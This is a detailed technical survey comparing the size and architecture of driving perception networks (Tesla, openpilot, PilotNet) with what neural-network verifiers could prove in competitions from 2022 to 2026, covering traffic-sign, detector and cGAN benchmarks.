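In 2017, Reluplex could verify ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units and 13,000 parameters. PilotNet had about 350 times as many hidden units and 20 times as many parameters. By 2022, the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks had between 55,460 and 286,820 ReLU units, compared with PilotNet's 107,000 hidden units, and they had at least ten times as many parameters as PilotNet. But PilotNet's input image had 13 times as many values as a CIFAR image, and NVIDIA trained PilotNet only to match human steering, whereas the competition networks were trained partly with certified training.

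A robustness property is easy to write for a network with one output number, because it needs only a single limit δ on how far the steering value may move. The 2016 paper lists finding methods to verify robustness as future work. PilotNet remained a research system. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) still call the original version experimental in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, although by then the best version steered about 500 km on highways between human takeovers.

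### Tesla's networks before and after the 2019 computer

Tesla's production networks were already much larger in 2018, according to outsiders. In a forum post, the user S4WRXTTCS described a network in software version 40.1 that took a single image of 416 by 640 pixels in two colour channels. The user inferred from the file size that it had slightly fewer than 15 million parameters. The network calculated in 8-bit integers and output 16 grey-scale maps, which other software had to turn into control decisions.

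Version 9 of the software, released in 2018, contained a much bigger network. According to *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*, a forum analysis of its files, the network took in two successive frames of 1280 by 960 pixels in three colours, or 7.4 million values, against about half a million in version 8. One set of weights served all eight cameras. The analyst estimated that each camera network in version 8 had 26 million weights and that the version 9 network had about five times as many as the comparable part of version 8, which gives at most 130 million. The analyst also described the new network as ten times larger than Google's Inception V1, on which Tesla modelled it. Inception V1 has roughly 7 million weights, so this comparison suggests about 70 million.

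This network may not have driven any car. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla's New Autopilot Neural Net is a 'Monster'* (2018) spread the estimate in October 2018, and Elon Musk replied that press coverage had significantly overestimated the improvement. In a later forum thread, *Neural Networks*, the analyst accepted that a different network in the same files was probably driving the cars. The analyst guessed that the large network could process only about three frames per second on the cars' existing computer.

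Tesla's next computer removed much of that limit. At its Autonomy Day in April 2019, Tesla said the computer could perform 144 trillion operations per second, against 30 trillion for NVIDIA's Xavier (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, 2019). The hardware still limited the size of the networks. Patel and Kostovic argue in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (2023) that the need for fast answers at low power sharply limits the size of the models Tesla can put in a car.

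### One backbone with many heads

In August 2021 Tesla's engineers explained their vision system in unusual detail at the company's AI Day, in talks transcribed in *post Tesla AI day 2021*. Each car has eight cameras. Andrej Karpathy, who led the vision team, said the input was 1280 by 960 pixels, with 12 bits per value, at about 36 frames per second. An outsider's recording from a car, reported by Electrek, supports this frame rate. It shows 36 frames per second for every camera except the reversing camera, which delivers 30.

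With one value per pixel, the eight cameras supply 9.8 million values at each instant, 65 times as many as VGG-16 takes. A perturbation radius of 1/255 of the full range, which is one step in an 8-bit image, is 16 steps in the cameras' 12-bit format.

The basic design was what Tesla calls a HydraNet. A backbone turns each picture into maps of features at several resolutions. The fine maps hold small details, while each unit of the coarse maps draws on most of the picture. A feature pyramid then exchanges information between these scales. In Karpathy's example, a small patch might or might not show a car, and the coarse maps can show that the patch lies at the vanishing point of a highway, which makes a car more likely. Separate heads then take the shared features as input, one for vehicles and others for traffic lights, lanes and so on. For every position in a grid, the vehicle head outputs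 whether a car is there and, if so, its position, size and type.

The shared backbone saves computation and lets engineers change one head without retesting the others. Tesla trained the whole network together only occasionally. In between, engineers stored the backbone's features on disk and retrained just the heads.

That routine would help a verifier a little. The lower and upper limits of the backbone's neurons for a given picture and radius don't change while the backbone stays fixed, so a verifier could reuse them for each new head. A joint training run changes the backbone's weights, so the verifier would have to recompute all the limits.

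Bound propagation can handle the operations that the shared backbone and most of a feature pyramid need. To combine maps of different resolutions, the network resizes them by resampling, which makes each new value a weighted average of nearby old ones. The weights are constants, so resampling is as easy to bound as a convolution. The classifiers in the previous section mostly lacked resampling because they produce one label and never have to enlarge a map.

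### From eight pictures to one top-down map

Predictions in a single picture were enough for staying in a highway lane, but they failed when Tesla tried to make cars drive themselves across parking lots. The planner needs the kerb's position on the ground, which its position in a picture does not determine. If a camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the road X metres away appears 1,400/X pixels below the horizon. At 50 metres that is 28 pixels, and misplacing the kerb by one pixel shifts its estimated position by almost two metres. At 10 metres the same mistake shifts it by about seven centimetres.

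Tesla first combined the pictures with hand-written C++ code, whose many settings were extremely hard to tune. Large vehicles were another problem, because one could span five of the eight cameras, and no single picture showed all of it. The 2021 design therefore merges the features of all cameras inside the network and makes its predictions directly in a top-down map.

The first step in the merge corrects for slight differences in camera angle between cars. A rectification layer resamples each camera's picture into the view of a standard virtual camera. For one car with a fixed calibration, this resampling is linear in the pixels, so a verifier can represent it exactly. If the property also has to cover small changes in the camera's angle, the sampling positions vary and the step is no longer linear.

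The second step is harder to verify. Geometry roughly determines which pixels show a given point on the ground, but a slope shifts those pixels and another car may hide the point. The network therefore has to choose which pixels to use based on what is in the images. Tesla did this with attention, the central operation in transformers, which works as follows for one cell of the map.

1. A small network turns the cell's position into a list of numbers q, the query.
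2. Each patch i of each camera picture supplies two lists, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
3. The query and key give a score, sᵢ = q · kᵢ, which is high when the patch suits the cell.
4. The scores become positive weights that add up to one, and the cell receives the weighted average of the values:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

cell = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

In Tesla's description, the query depends only on the cell's position, so for a fixed car it is constant and the scores are linear in the keys. The difficulty starts when the network multiplies each weight wᵢ by its value vᵢ, because both change with the picture. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input, but splitting a product of two varying numbers into finitely many cases does not make it linear.

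Simple bounds on such products can be very loose. If two patches both have a value of exactly 1 and each weight can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the cell is always 1, because the weights add up to one. Plain interval bounds treat the weights as independent and give a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Tighter methods exist, but the classifiers that tools were verifying in 2022 contained no attention.

### How memory of earlier frames enters

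Images from a single moment do not show whether a car is parked or waiting, or what was on a sign 50 metres back. Tesla's 2021 network therefore stores the merged features in two queues. One adds an entry about every 27 milliseconds, so that the network can keep track of a pedestrian or car that is briefly hidden. The other adds an entry each time the car travels a fixed distance, because with the first queue alone the network could lose a lane marking while the car waited at a red light. The queues also record the car's speed and acceleration.

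*Tesla AI Day*, a viewer's notes on the slides, gives the size of these features as 20 × 80 × 256 × 60. If this means a grid of 20 by 80 cells, with 256 numbers per cell and 60 time steps, the stored features total about 24.6 million numbers and, at 27 milliseconds per step, cover about 1.6 seconds.

A video module then fuses the stored features. Tesla tried several kinds, and Karpathy singled out a spatial recurrent network. A recurrent network carries numbers from one frame to the next and updates them with each new picture. Tesla arranged these numbers in a two-dimensional grid that represents the ground, and the network updates only the part near the car. It can leave a cell unchanged while a passing vehicle blocks the view and update it once the view is clear.

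A common rule for such an update is

new = (1 − z) · old + z · candidate

where z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the picture and the old state. This is again a product of varying numbers, and here the result feeds back into the next step. Suppose the old state and the candidate both lie between 0.9 and 1. The new state must lie there too, whatever z is. If z can take any value from 0 to 1, plain intervals return a range from 0 to 2. Feeding that range into the next frame gives 0 to 3, and after ten frames the range is 0 to 11, although the true range has not changed.

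The classifiers verified at the time processed each picture independently, so this accumulation did not arise in their proofs. For a recurrent network, a verifier can treat ten frames as one network ten times as deep, which multiplies the number of neurons and varying inputs. Alternatively, it can check a single frame and let the memory take any value within some range. This makes the memory an additional input and requires a proof that it stays within that range.

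### Occupancy and lanes in 2022

At its second AI Day, in 2022, Tesla presented an occupancy network that it said was running in every Tesla with the company's own driving computer. The network takes video from all eight cameras and predicts whether each location around the car is occupied, what is there and how it is moving. It can follow the curve of a turning articulated bus, which an object detector would have to represent with one or two boxes. Much like the 2021 network, it rectifies the images, extracts features with a backbone and feature pyramid, and uses attention from positions in 3D space to the images. It then aligns features from earlier moments to account for the car's movement, and upsampling layers produce the 3D grid. Tesla said the network ran in about 10 milliseconds.

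A separate network for lanes was even further from anything a verifier handled. It describes the road as a sequence of points, much as a language model produces a sentence. At each step it picks the most probable location for the next point, records whether that point starts, continues or branches off a lane, and feeds the choice back in. An arbitrarily small change in an image can change which location it picks, and every later step then starts from a different input. A proof would have to show that the choice stays the same at every step, or follow each alternative to the end. The maker reports that the network has 75 million parameters, runs in just under 10 milliseconds and draws 8 watts.

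In 2021 Karpathy spoke only of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. The total given in the 2022 talks was about a billion parameters across all networks in the car, with around 1,000 output signals. Touretzky (2022) also recorded this total in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*. Tesla did not release the model files, so these figures are the company's own statements. The total is also of little use for judging any single proof, since a property of one output involves only the networks that feed it.

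### Mobileye and openpilot

The figures for Mobileye, which supplies camera chips and software to many carmakers, are less reliable because they come from a forum post that names no source. A member of the *Neural Networks* forum thread claimed that Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip could do 0.25 trillion operations per second and the EyeQ4 2.5 trillion, and that the EyeQ4 handled eight cameras. These figures describe the chips, so they don't give the networks' parameter counts. If they are right, eight cameras at 30 frames per second would leave the EyeQ4 about 10 billion operations per picture, while VGG-16 needs about 30 billion for one small photograph. Mobileye's networks would then have needed little computation, but they could still have been hard to verify.

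Comma.ai is the exception, because its model files are public. The company sells a device that owners fit to their cars, and its openpilot software steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) reports that openpilot supported more than 150 car models, had over 1,500 monthly users and had driven more than 40 million miles in six years.

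Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, examined openpilot's model, Supercombo, and trained their own version because comma.ai had not released its training code or most of its data. Supercombo takes two consecutive frames from one camera, each as six planes of 128 by 256 values, for a total of 393,216 values. The backbone is EfficientNet-B2, which has 9.2 million parameters. In the researchers' version, a gated recurrent unit, which uses an update rule like the one above, carries 512 numbers from frame to frame. The original model outputs 6,609 numbers, including five candidate paths of 33 points each, lane lines, road edges and the position and speed of vehicles ahead. Both versions drove well on highways but not on city streets.

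ENOT-AutoDL's *supercombo-acceleration* includes a version of openpilot's model cut down to one task. The file is 50.5 MB, so at four bytes per parameter it can hold at most 12.6 million parameters. ENOT-AutoDL measured 473 million multiply-and-add steps for one pass. By 2026, openpilot's vision encoder alone had 352.9 million parameters, according to *Lao Siji* (2026).

| Network | Input values at each step | Parameters | Basis for the parameter count |
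|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, 2016 (research) | 39,600 | 250,000 | Maker |
| Tesla, software 40.1 | 532,480 | just under 15 million | Outsider's estimate from file size |
| Tesla, large version 9 network, 2018 | 7.4 million for a front camera | 70 to 130 million | Outsider's estimate, possibly not the driving network |
| Tesla lane network, 2022 | eight cameras | 75 million | Maker |
| All Tesla networks together, 2022 | eight cameras | about 1 billion | Maker |
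| openpilot Supercombo, 2022 | 393,216 | up to 12.6 million in a one-task version | Size of a public file |

Supercombo had less than a tenth of VGG-16's parameters and an input only 2.6 times as large, so its size alone would not have prevented the verifiers of 2022 from handling it. Its recurrent unit and the question of what to prove about it were bigger obstacles.

Proving local robustness for a single output would be of limited use here, because openpilot limits how far the steering can turn in one step. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) calculates that a single wrong frame can therefore shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. An attacker has to mislead the network over many frames in a row, so a useful proof has to cover many frames. Ten successive runs of Supercombo process eleven frames, or about 2.2 million pixel values, and the recurrent unit links each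 run to the one before.

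## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks taken from driving, and how many of their properties were proved

Changan's segmentation networks brought a driving task into the competition in 2022. The 2026 edition had four benchmarks with road scenes: a set of traffic-sign classifiers, two small object detectors, and networks that generate images of a car ahead and estimate its distance. A fifth benchmark, from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, is relevant because its input is as large as a car camera's image. The table gives the best tool's results for 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

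| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB sign detector | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| cGAN, car ahead | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The tools proved 85 of these 183 instances. Sixty-six of the proofs are for one small detector, and the other 19 are for networks with two or five varying inputs.

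### Traffic signs and weights of plus or minus one

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara released the traffic-sign benchmark in May 2023. A car has to find a sign in the picture and then identify it. Their networks only identify signs, in pictures already cropped to a single sign. The pictures come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training and 12,630 test pictures in 43 classes.

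The networks are binarized, which means that nearly all their weights are either +1 or −1 and that most units also output +1 or −1. A weight then takes one bit of memory instead of 32. The largest of the three networks fits into 226 kilobytes, while the same network with ordinary weights would need 6,932. That is the attraction for a car, where memory and power are limited. In a few layers the networks also use batch normalisation, a rescaling step with ordinary real-valued parameters. Postovan and Eraşcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, give these sizes and accuracies:

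| Picture size | Parameters | Of these, real-valued | Correct on German signs | Correct on Belgian signs | Correct on Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% | not tested | not tested |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |

The networks lost 7 to 15 points of accuracy on the Belgian and Chinese tests, even though these cover only the sign classes that each country shares with Germany (23 for Belgium and 15 for China).

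The designers wanted few parameters, partly to make verification easier. Postovan and Eraşcu tried many combinations of layers in a companion paper, *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023). Adding max pooling to a small network cut the parameters more than fifteenfold, but accuracy fell sharply, in one case to 1.42 percent. Batch normalisation after the pooling recovered part of the loss. For 64-pixel images, a version with 159,584 parameters labelled 93.83 percent of the German signs correctly. The benchmark uses a version with eleven times as many parameters, which is 2.6 percentage points more accurate.

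Each instance pairs one test picture with a radius of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. At a radius of 10, a pixel value of 24 may lie anywhere between 14 and 34. The benchmark uses three randomly chosen pictures per network and tests each at all five radii, which makes 45 instances. The six-hour budget allows 480 seconds for each.

### Why the sign function loosens the bounds

A binarized unit adds up its inputs and applies the sign function to the sum z:

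sign(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 if z < 0

Suppose a verifier knows that z lies between l = −0.01 and u = 0.01. A ReLU would turn this into an output between 0 and 0.01. A sign unit can output either −1 or 1, and narrowing the range doesn't help as long as it includes both signs. The tightest straight lines that a verifier can put around the function are these:

sign(z) ≥ −1 and sign(z) ≥ 2z/u − 1
sign(z) ≤ 1 and sign(z) ≤ 2z/|l| + 1

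The flat lines at −1 and 1 do not depend on z, so contributions from the same pixel can no longer cancel in the backward pass. The sloping lines do depend on z, but their slope here is 200, which multiplies any looseness from earlier layers, whereas the upper line for a ReLU never has a slope above 1.

Splitting into cases works at least as well as it does for a ReLU, because in each case the output is a constant. The trouble is the number of units that need splitting. The 30-pixel network is simple enough to show how it grows. Its first layer has 16 filters, its second 32, and a final layer computes the 43 class scores:

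| Layer | Inputs to each unit | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 27 pixel values | 12,544 | 432 |
| Second convolution | 64 values of ±1 | 23,328 | 2,048 |
| Scores | 23,328 values of ±1 | 43 | 1,003,104 |

A first-layer unit adds 27 pixel values, each with a plus or minus sign. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to 27ε, which is 27 at the smallest radius and 405 at the largest. A unit is unstable if its sum is closer to zero than this.

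In the second layer, a single flipped input changes the sum by 2, so a unit with a sum of 6 changes its output once four of its 64 inputs flip. In the last layer, one flip can change the difference between two class scores by 4. If the right class leads by 400, a hundred flips in the wrong direction, fewer than one unit in 200, remove that lead. A verifier that bounds the units separately has to count all the unstable ones as flipping in the worst direction together, even if no single picture could cause that.

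The property is also stricter than it looks, because a tie between a wrong class and the right one counts as a counterexample. Ties are very rare between ordinary real-valued scores, but this network's scores are sums of ±1, so they are whole numbers and can tie more easily.

Such networks can also be verified without straight lines. Postovan and Eraşcu review a 2018 method that translates binarized networks into logic formulas, which a solver for problems like 3-SAT can then check. It covered fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, without the convolutions that the traffic-sign networks need. In 2021, another group extended Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to sign activation functions and verified a classifier for pictures of clothing that was only 70.97 percent accurate.

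### Counterexamples in 2023 and 2026, and no proofs

According to the discussion before the 2023 competition, no tool from 2022 could handle the new benchmark. Four of the seven tools in 2023 returned answers for it. Penalties in the table are for wrong answers or for claimed counterexamples that the organisers could not confirm. A dash means the tool did not enter or settled no properties.

| Tool | Falsified 2023 | Penalties 2023 | Falsified 2026 | Penalties 2026 |
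|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | – | – |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 22 | 0 |

No tool proved any of the properties in 2023 or 2026. A proof in 2024 or 2025 is unlikely, because α,β-CROWN also led the competition in those years and still had none in 2026.

According to the benchmark paper's abstract, the four tools handled between 6 and 36 instances. These numbers appear to be the counts of 7 and 39 with the number of penalties subtracted. α,β-CROWN's total of −60 points confirms the count of 39, because it requires 39 correct answers at 10 points each and three penalties of 150. Marabou won the benchmark with 30 points, the only positive total, and so received the full score of 100 after settling 18 of the 45 instances.

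The properties went unproved mostly because they were false, not because the verifiers were too weak. In 2023 the property could have been true in at most six instances, and in 2026 in at most nine. Counterexamples were found for the others, so no verifier could have proved them. The designers had chosen the networks for accuracy and small size, and they describe no training against attacks. A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius around the same picture, so the nine unresolved instances are probably among the smaller radii. The number of instances with a radius of 1 is also nine.

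These counterexamples are harder to find than those for ordinary networks. The usual attack follows the slope of the network's output with respect to the pixels, but a sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so its slope gives no direction. Developers train binarized networks by using the sign function to compute the output and a smoother function to compute the slopes, and an attack can do the same. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard slope-following attack and found as many counterexamples as the best tools on CIFAR-100, entered this benchmark in 2026 and found none.

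The nine penalties of 2023 remain unexplained, though Postovan and Eraşcu wrote that they were investigating them. Rounding is a plausible cause. In a binarized network, an error of a millionth in one sum can push it across zero and change the unit's output by 2, whereas in a ReLU network the same error changes the result by a similarly small amount. Two programs that round differently can therefore disagree about the label of the same picture. The competition's tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs is too small to cover such jumps, but the 2026 edition produced no penalties on this benchmark. The stricter check on inputs may also explain why α,β-CROWN's count fell from 39 to 36.

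A proof on this benchmark would mean that the network keeps its label for one cropped photograph under faint noise. It would not cover finding the sign, or the dirt, faded paint and half-hidden signs that motivated the benchmark. The networks' ordinary mistakes are a larger problem than their sensitivity to noise. The best of the three networks mislabels about 450 of the 12,630 test pictures. A group of 25 conventional networks had already reached 99.46 percent accuracy on this test, or about 70 mistakes, and people reach 98.84 percent. The counterexamples are more immediately useful, because a developer can add them to the training data.

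The benchmark provides little information about the networks that cars run. The Tesla network described in the forum post computed in 8-bit integers, which allow 256 values, compared with two in a binarized network, so a small change in a sum usually changes a unit's output by one small step. The results for binarized networks do not show that 8-bit networks would be as fragile or as hard to bound.

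### A detector for pictures of 52 by 52 pixels

The α,β-CROWN team built the YOLO benchmark to bring object detection into the competition. YOLO is a family of detectors that predict all their boxes in a single pass through the network. The team started from YOLOv2 and replaced its backbone with a much smaller network. The resulting model divides the picture into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each. Each box has 25 numbers, which in YOLOv2's usual format are four for position and size, one for confidence, and 20 for the possible classes.

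The benchmark's parameter count is uncertain. Ladner and colleagues list 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs, but a network that reads 52-by-52-pixel colour images has 8,112 inputs. The listed figures are also nearly identical to those of a benchmark for database software, so they were probably put in the wrong row.

The property says that some box must still report the object:

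for all allowed x′: there is a box i with confidence(i) > t and class(i) = the object's class

Here t is a fixed threshold, and the box may be a different one for each x′. This is easier to prove than local robustness for a classifier, where the right class has to score higher than every wrong class and a single loose bound can make the proof fail. For the detector, one box out of 845 is enough, so a verifier can prove the property by picking the box whose confidence exceeds t by the most and showing that it passes the threshold for every x′.

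The training also helped. The team trained the network against attacks and added an ℓ1 term to the training objective. An ℓ1 term penalises large absolute values, usually of the weights. In the bounding method described earlier, noise of radius ε lowers the guaranteed margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training that shrinks the weights tends to preserve more of the margin.

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances in 2026, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. No tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, which computes bounds but never splits into cases, proved only eight. α,β-CROWN typically needed between two and seven seconds for a proof, although the limits average 300 seconds per instance. Its failures therefore don't look like proofs that ran slightly over time. The tool either finished almost at once or got nowhere.

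These 66 proofs are the best result in the competition for a driving-related network whose whole input image can vary. How much they cover depends on the perturbation radius and the threshold t, and the benchmark's description includes neither.

Even with generous values for both, a carmaker could not conclude that the detector finds the object, because the property covers only the network's raw output. The detector then runs a clean-up step that compares overlapping boxes, keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes the others. If this step compares boxes of all classes, a phantom box with a confidence of 0.8 can cause the correct box, with a confidence of 0.6, to be deleted. The proof would still hold, but the pedestrian would be missing from the list that the planner receives. A property that covered the clean-up step would also have to limit the phantom boxes.

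The resolution limits the usefulness of the network itself. If the picture covers a view of 60 degrees, each of its 52 columns covers a little over one degree. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away covers slightly less than one degree, so they are less than one pixel wide. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, like those from Tesla's cameras, the same pedestrian is about 20 pixels wide. A carmaker would need inputs of that size, and all of the competition's proofs about detectors are for much smaller ones.

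### Counterexamples at the size of a camera picture

The Collins Aerospace network does have an input of this size, with 1.2 million varying inputs. It has 1.8 million parameters and uses convolution, pooling and squaring operations. In 2026, four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and N2v) falsified all six instances, and a fifth, NNV, falsified two.

The competition's report does not describe this benchmark's task or the source of its training data. From the numbers, the network appears to be an object detector. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, and this is a standard input size for the later YOLO detectors, the smallest of which have just under two million parameters. Some later YOLO detectors also square a number to calculate the width and height of a box. By coincidence, a Tesla camera picture of 1280 by 960 pixels with one value per pixel has the same number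 of values. Since Collins supplies the aircraft industry, the network was probably meant for an aircraft, perhaps to recognise objects from the air or on the ground.

The organisers allowed an hour for each instance, compared with 300 seconds for the small detector, but finding a counterexample takes far less computation than a proof. To search for one, a tool runs the network on a picture, computes how the output depends on the pixels, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. Each round takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, and a detector of this size can process many pictures per second.

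To prove a property, a verifier has to bound the units inside the network, and in the backward pass each unit it bounds gets one weight for every varying input. With 1.2 million inputs at four bytes each, that is 4.9 megabytes per unit, so the largest graphics card in the competition, with 24 gigabytes, could hold the weights of fewer than 5,000 units at a time. The 52-pixel detector takes 32 kilobytes per unit, so the same card could hold the weights of about 740,000. Verifiers avoid some of this memory use because they need the full calculation only for units that may be unstable, and a unit in an early convolution depends on only a small patch of the picture. But a detector that processes 640 by 640 pictures has millions of units, and those in its deeper layers depend on large parts of the picture.

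The six results show that tools can load a network of this size and attack it. They do not show that any tool could prove a true property of it, since all six properties were false. The counterexamples are still useful to an engineer because they show that the network violates the stated requirement in every case tried, which would be reason enough to retrain it.

### Two free inputs: the CCTSDB detector

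CCTSDB is a collection of Chinese road scenes for training traffic-sign detectors. The benchmark of that name has two networks of about 100,000 parameters and 39 instances. Four tools settled all 39 in 2026, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. This is unsurprising because only two numbers may vary, so the tools can divide the two-dimensional range into small pieces, as they do for the two-level lattice networks.

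Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of this benchmark either, so it is unclear what the two numbers represent. If they describe the brightness and contrast of a picture, or the position of a sticker on a sign, a proof would cover every brightness level or position in the range, which would be useful to a safety engineer. If they are just two pixel values, the same proof would be of almost no use, because real disturbances never affect only two values. The detector, with 100,000 parameters, is also far smaller than the cars' networks, although results for the lattice networks suggest that parameter count would matter little with so few free inputs.

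The 28 counterexamples are the more surprising result, because the detector failed in 72 percent of the instances even though an attacker could vary only two numbers. The proposers may have selected hard cases, so the 72 percent is not an estimate of how often such a detector fails on ordinary pictures.

### A car ahead at a given distance

Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University trained a network to generate the pictures for their driving property instead of starting from a photograph. Their benchmark uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces a picture from a few numbers, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated.

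The generator receives five numbers. One is the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. It draws the view from the following car at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator scores whether the image is real or generated and estimates the distance. The proposers joined the two networks into one with five inputs and two outputs, which makes the image an intermediate step. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers.

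The property requires the estimated distance to match the requested one. With d for the requested distance, s for the four other numbers and d̂ for the estimate:

if |d − d₀| ≤ r and s lies in a small box, then |d̂ − d₀| ≤ R

R is slightly larger than r. For example, with invented numbers, if the requested distance is between 19 and 21 metres, the estimate might have to be between 18 and 22.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 instances in 2026 and falsified twelve. PyRAT also proved eight, with eleven counterexamples, while NeuralSAT proved four and the other sound tools none. SobolBox, which only samples inputs, is credited in the results table with nine verified instances. It also found ten counterexamples and drew two penalties. Since 21 instances minus twelve counterexamples leaves nine, the simplest reading is that SobolBox declared the property true wherever its samples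 revealed no violation. It was wrong twice, and its ninth "verified" instance is the one that no sound tool settled. That instance should stay in the unresolved column.

Unlike local robustness, this property can cover a car ahead moving closer, because it is stated over a range of distances and includes all the pictures in between. The verifier has only five varying inputs to handle, which is why tools can prove properties of a 68-million-parameter network here.

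The proof, however, covers only the pictures that the generator draws, and the property does not require them to look like real roads. The discriminator learned to estimate distance alongside the generator that it checks. If the generator draws every car too small and the discriminator has learned to expect this, the estimates match the requested distances and the property holds. If an instance fails, either network could be at fault. A carmaker would also have no interest in the discriminator, because it never runs in a car.

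The obvious remedy is to replace the discriminator with the network that the vehicle will run. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak did nearly this in another benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings, and the real controller then processes that image. The property requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula. In 2026, eight tools that compute sound bounds settled all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The whole network has only 203,000 parameters, and its controller is a research example, but a carmaker could use the same arrangement to check a lane-keeping network itself over a range of positions. The carmaker would also need to show by testing that the generator's images cover what the camera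 will see.

A benchmark can describe changes to the input physically and still give the verifier ranges of pixel values. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, was built by moving a simulated camera and recording the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently between these limits. This allows every picture the moving camera could take, but also a vast number it could not, and the network has to be right about those too. The movements therefore have to be tiny, about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a camera that records 36 frames per second moves 83 centimetres between frames, about 80,000 times as far as the camera in MetaRoom.

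### A cruise controller on which two tools disagree

One new benchmark in 2026 is named after a driving application, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead, but it does not involve perception. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so on at least one instance α,β-CROWN reported a proof where another tool reported a counterexample. Neither tool lost points for this.

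The competition's rules allow this if the counterexample breaks the output condition only within the 0.0001 tolerance. Both answers may even be defensible, if the network's output reaches the limit without crossing it in exact arithmetic but crosses it slightly when a computer rounds. A car would run the rounded version. If a controller's limit has a safety margin of a metre, a violation in the fourth decimal place would not matter, and an engineer could settle the disagreement by tightening the limit slightly and running the proof again.

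## 2020 to 2026: research papers on driving perception networks

Research groups that publish outside the competition choose their own networks, pictures and time limits. Some have worked on networks with tens of millions of parameters and on pictures larger than those from Tesla's cameras. The guarantees for the largest of these networks are only statistical, meaning that they hold with a stated probability for a randomly drawn allowed input. They are weaker than deterministic proofs, the only kind that has counted as "proved" so far, which hold for every allowed input. A tool can obtain a statistical guarantee just by running the network on many samples, without computing bounds on the neurons inside.

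### A runway detector with 17 million parameters

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA proved in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024) that a detector keeps its box on a runway when the picture changes slightly. The network is meant for aircraft, but a car's detector must also draw boxes around objects.

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together. The property requires the IoU to stay at or above 0.5 for every allowed picture x′:

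for all allowed x′: IoU(box(x′), true box) ≥ 0.5

Bound propagation first gives a lower and an upper limit for each edge of the predicted box. The verifier must then find the lowest IoU possible within these limits. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and each predicted edge lies within 1 of the true one. Interval arithmetic pairs the smallest possible overlap, 8 × 8 = 64, with the largest possible predicted box, 12 × 12 = 144, although no single box has both. The resulting lower limit on the IoU is 64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36, which is too low for a proof.

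Cohen and colleagues showed that the IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst of them has an IoU of 0.64, so the property holds.

The network takes colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 input values. It has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, whose sizes imply about 16.9 million parameters and 918,000 ReLU units. Nearly all the parameters are in one fully connected layer. The test used 40 synthetic pictures of one runway in Reykjavík in clear weather, from about 600 metres to two kilometres away. The table shows the share of pictures with a proof when CROWN supplied the limits on the edges.

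| Change to the picture | Effective input dimension | Size of the change and share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on every value | 196,608 | 0.0004: 97.2%; 0.0006: 75.0%; 0.0008: 27.8% |
| Brightness of the whole picture | 1 | 0.004: 94.4%; 0.006: 86.1%; 0.008: 66.7% |
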